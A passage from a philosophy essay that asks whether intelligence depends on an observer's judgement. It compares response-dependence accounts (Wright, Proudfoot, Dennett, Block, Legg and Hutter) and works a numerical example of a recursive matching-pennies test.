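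The philosopher Simon Blackburn raised the same difficulty about morals. He argued that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it wouldn't become permissible, and people would just have got worse. For colour, defenders of response-dependence reply by tying the concept to normal observers as they actually are. If everybody woke up colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would still be red, because they look red to people as we are now. By the same reasoning, a future change of opinion wouldn't make the woman's repair unintelligent. But the villagers could tie the word "intelligent" to themselves in the same way, and the reply doesn't help when people's present opinion is already wrong.

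Moral relativists face a related objection, that they can't account for progress. If the villagers' grandchildren come to admire the woman's repairs, we want to say they have noticed something their grandparents missed, not just that they use a different standard.

Dennett could criticise the villagers more directly, because assuming that the woman is reasoning about the pump lets someone predict which part she will examine next, while crediting her with a knack doesn't. Proudfoot relies on normal judges in normal conditions. A typed conversation would keep the villagers from knowing that the woman was deaf, so they would still be the judges but couldn't use the rule that misled them.

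### What the judge is looking for

Suppose Clara asks what to look for in the film, and somebody tells her to look for actions that people judge to be intelligent. If she replaces "intelligent" with its definition, she has to look for actions that people judge to be actions that people judge to be intelligent. The word is still there, and however often she replaces it, she never gets an instruction she can follow.

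Gershenson can avoid this problem because his judges have criteria. If Clara's criterion is survival, she looks for whatever helped the castaway to survive. But then "intelligent" means "meets the speaker's criterion", which is the contextualist reading, and the claim that intelligence is an observer's judgement adds nothing to it.

Defenders of response-dependence leave the word on both sides of the definition and say this is harmless, since they aren't trying to teach the concept to someone who lacks it. They model their claim on an argument in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it, but disagree about whether the gods love it because it is pious or it is pious because the gods love it. In the same way, two people can accept that things are red if and only if normal observers judge them red, and still disagree about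 whether those judgements determine or merely detect which things are red. *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence* makes the more modest claim that our responses settle what counts as "yellow" but don't make things yellow.

As with colour, such a formula is empty if "normal" means whatever it takes to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the example that a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions, would believe it was circular. This is true, but it doesn't show that circles depend on us. Similarly, "An action is intelligent if and only if a perfect judge of intelligence would say so" is true but doesn't show that intelligence depends on a judge.

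Wright therefore set four requirements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to colour and shape. First, the description of the judge and the conditions mustn't be empty in this way. Second, it mustn't assume any facts about which things have the property. Third, anyone who understands the concept must be able to know by reflection that the formula is true. Fourth, there must be no better explanation of why the formula meets the first three than that the judgements determine the facts.

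Wright thinks that colour meets all four and shape does not. To judge by eye whether something is pear-shaped, one has to look at it from several sides and assume that its shape stays the same meanwhile, which presupposes that it already has a shape. Measurement also takes precedence over appearance. If the sides of a figure turn out to be unequal, it isn't a square, however square it looked, and we know only from experience that careful looking usually agrees with measurement.

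Intelligence resembles shape in both respects. A judge often needs a long conversation, and has to assume that the other player doesn't become cleverer or duller during it. Wright suggested that several people could look at an object from different sides at once. Similarly, several judges could question copies of one program at the same time, which may solve this difficulty.

It is harder to deny that judging intelligence resembles measurement, because people withdraw their verdict when they learn that a chess player copied his moves or that a hidden person typed a machine's replies. A defender can reply that conditions weren't normal in those cases. But if every discovery that overturns a verdict shows that conditions weren't normal, then "normal" just means conditions in which the verdict is right, and the formula is empty again.

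### Who judges the judge?

Clara has to understand what the castaway was trying to do, which seems to take some intelligence. But a formula that is supposed to settle which actions are intelligent can't require intelligent judges, because it would then assume that we already know which judges are intelligent. Wright found a similar problem in morals. To decide whether a man's remark was culpably insensitive, we want a judge with sound moral principles, but who has sound principles is itself a moral question.

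If being judged intelligent is what makes someone intelligent, there is also a regress, because Clara needs a judge, that judge needs another, and so on. Byrne describes a similar regress about thought, in which Martians work a human body by remote control. Whether the Martians can think may depend on whether they are puppets of Venusians, who may be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne removes this regress by replacing the Martians with a computer inside the body's head. But the ideal interpreter still has beliefs of her own, so her judgements can't explain what it is to have a belief. Similarly, an intelligent judge's judgements can't explain what it is to be intelligent.

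If judges could certify one another as intelligent, the test would be too easy to pass. Two chatbots that could only type "How clever you are!" would both count as intelligent, each on the other's judgement.

The regress doesn't arise if verdicts are only evidence of intelligence. A doctor can diagnose measles without first being examined, and Clara likewise needs to be able to judge, but nobody has to certify that ability first. Turing avoids the problem differently by using an "average" interrogator, who can be found without measuring the interrogators' intelligence.

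It is even possible to start with judges that have no intelligence at all. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a *recursive* test based on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Simple programs play against opponents drawn from a population of programs. Those that win often get a larger share of the next population, so the opponents become harder to beat. A program's new share is proportional to

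r × (old share) + (1 − r) × (score)

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the population changes.

In this invented example, r is 0.5 and the score is the proportion of games won. B always beats A, C always beats both, and programs of the same kind each win half their games against each other. At the start, A wins 30 per cent of its games, B wins 75 per cent and C wins 95 per cent.

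| Stage | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one round | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After two rounds | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

C becomes the most common opponent without anyone having to recognise that it is the best player. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested letting the same programs take turns as players and interrogators, so that the judges would improve along with the players. They thought the full procedure would take too much computation, and that a rating system like the one used in chess might be more practical.

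Their method doesn't need an intelligent judge at the start, but somebody still chose the game. Winning at matching pennies shows that a program can predict its opponent and avoid being predictable. We can't tell from the scores whether that is intelligence or only a small part of it.

The views compare as follows on the castaway, on Clara and Tom, and on the judge.

| View | The unseen shelter | Clara and Tom | What the judge looks for, and who may judge |
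|---|---|---|---|
| Any observer (Lagunez, Gershenson) | Taken literally, not intelligent; on a milder reading, nobody has yet classified it | Both can be right, each in their own context | Whatever the observer's criterion requires; anyone may judge |
| A normal judge (Proudfoot) | No answer, since her criterion is for computers; a wider version would ask what a normal judge would say | The normal judge's response decides, so one of them can be wrong | Which player is human; an average person judges |
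| Successful prediction (Dennett) | He had beliefs and goals, seen or unseen; how intelligent he was is a further question | Whoever predicts him better is right, with occasional ties | Whether treating him as rational predicts what he does; anyone may try |
| Tests that name their judge (Frosini, Mitropolsky and colleagues) | No result without a named judge | Each result holds for its own judge | Whatever the test specifies; a program may judge |
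| The inner process (Block) | Intelligent if the right kind of thinking produced it | At least one is mistaken | Evidence of how he produced it; the judge has no special authority |
| Measured performance (Legg and Hutter) | Adds a little to his score, seen or unseen | The calculation decides, once they agree on a reference machine | Nobody judges, but somebody chooses the reference machine |
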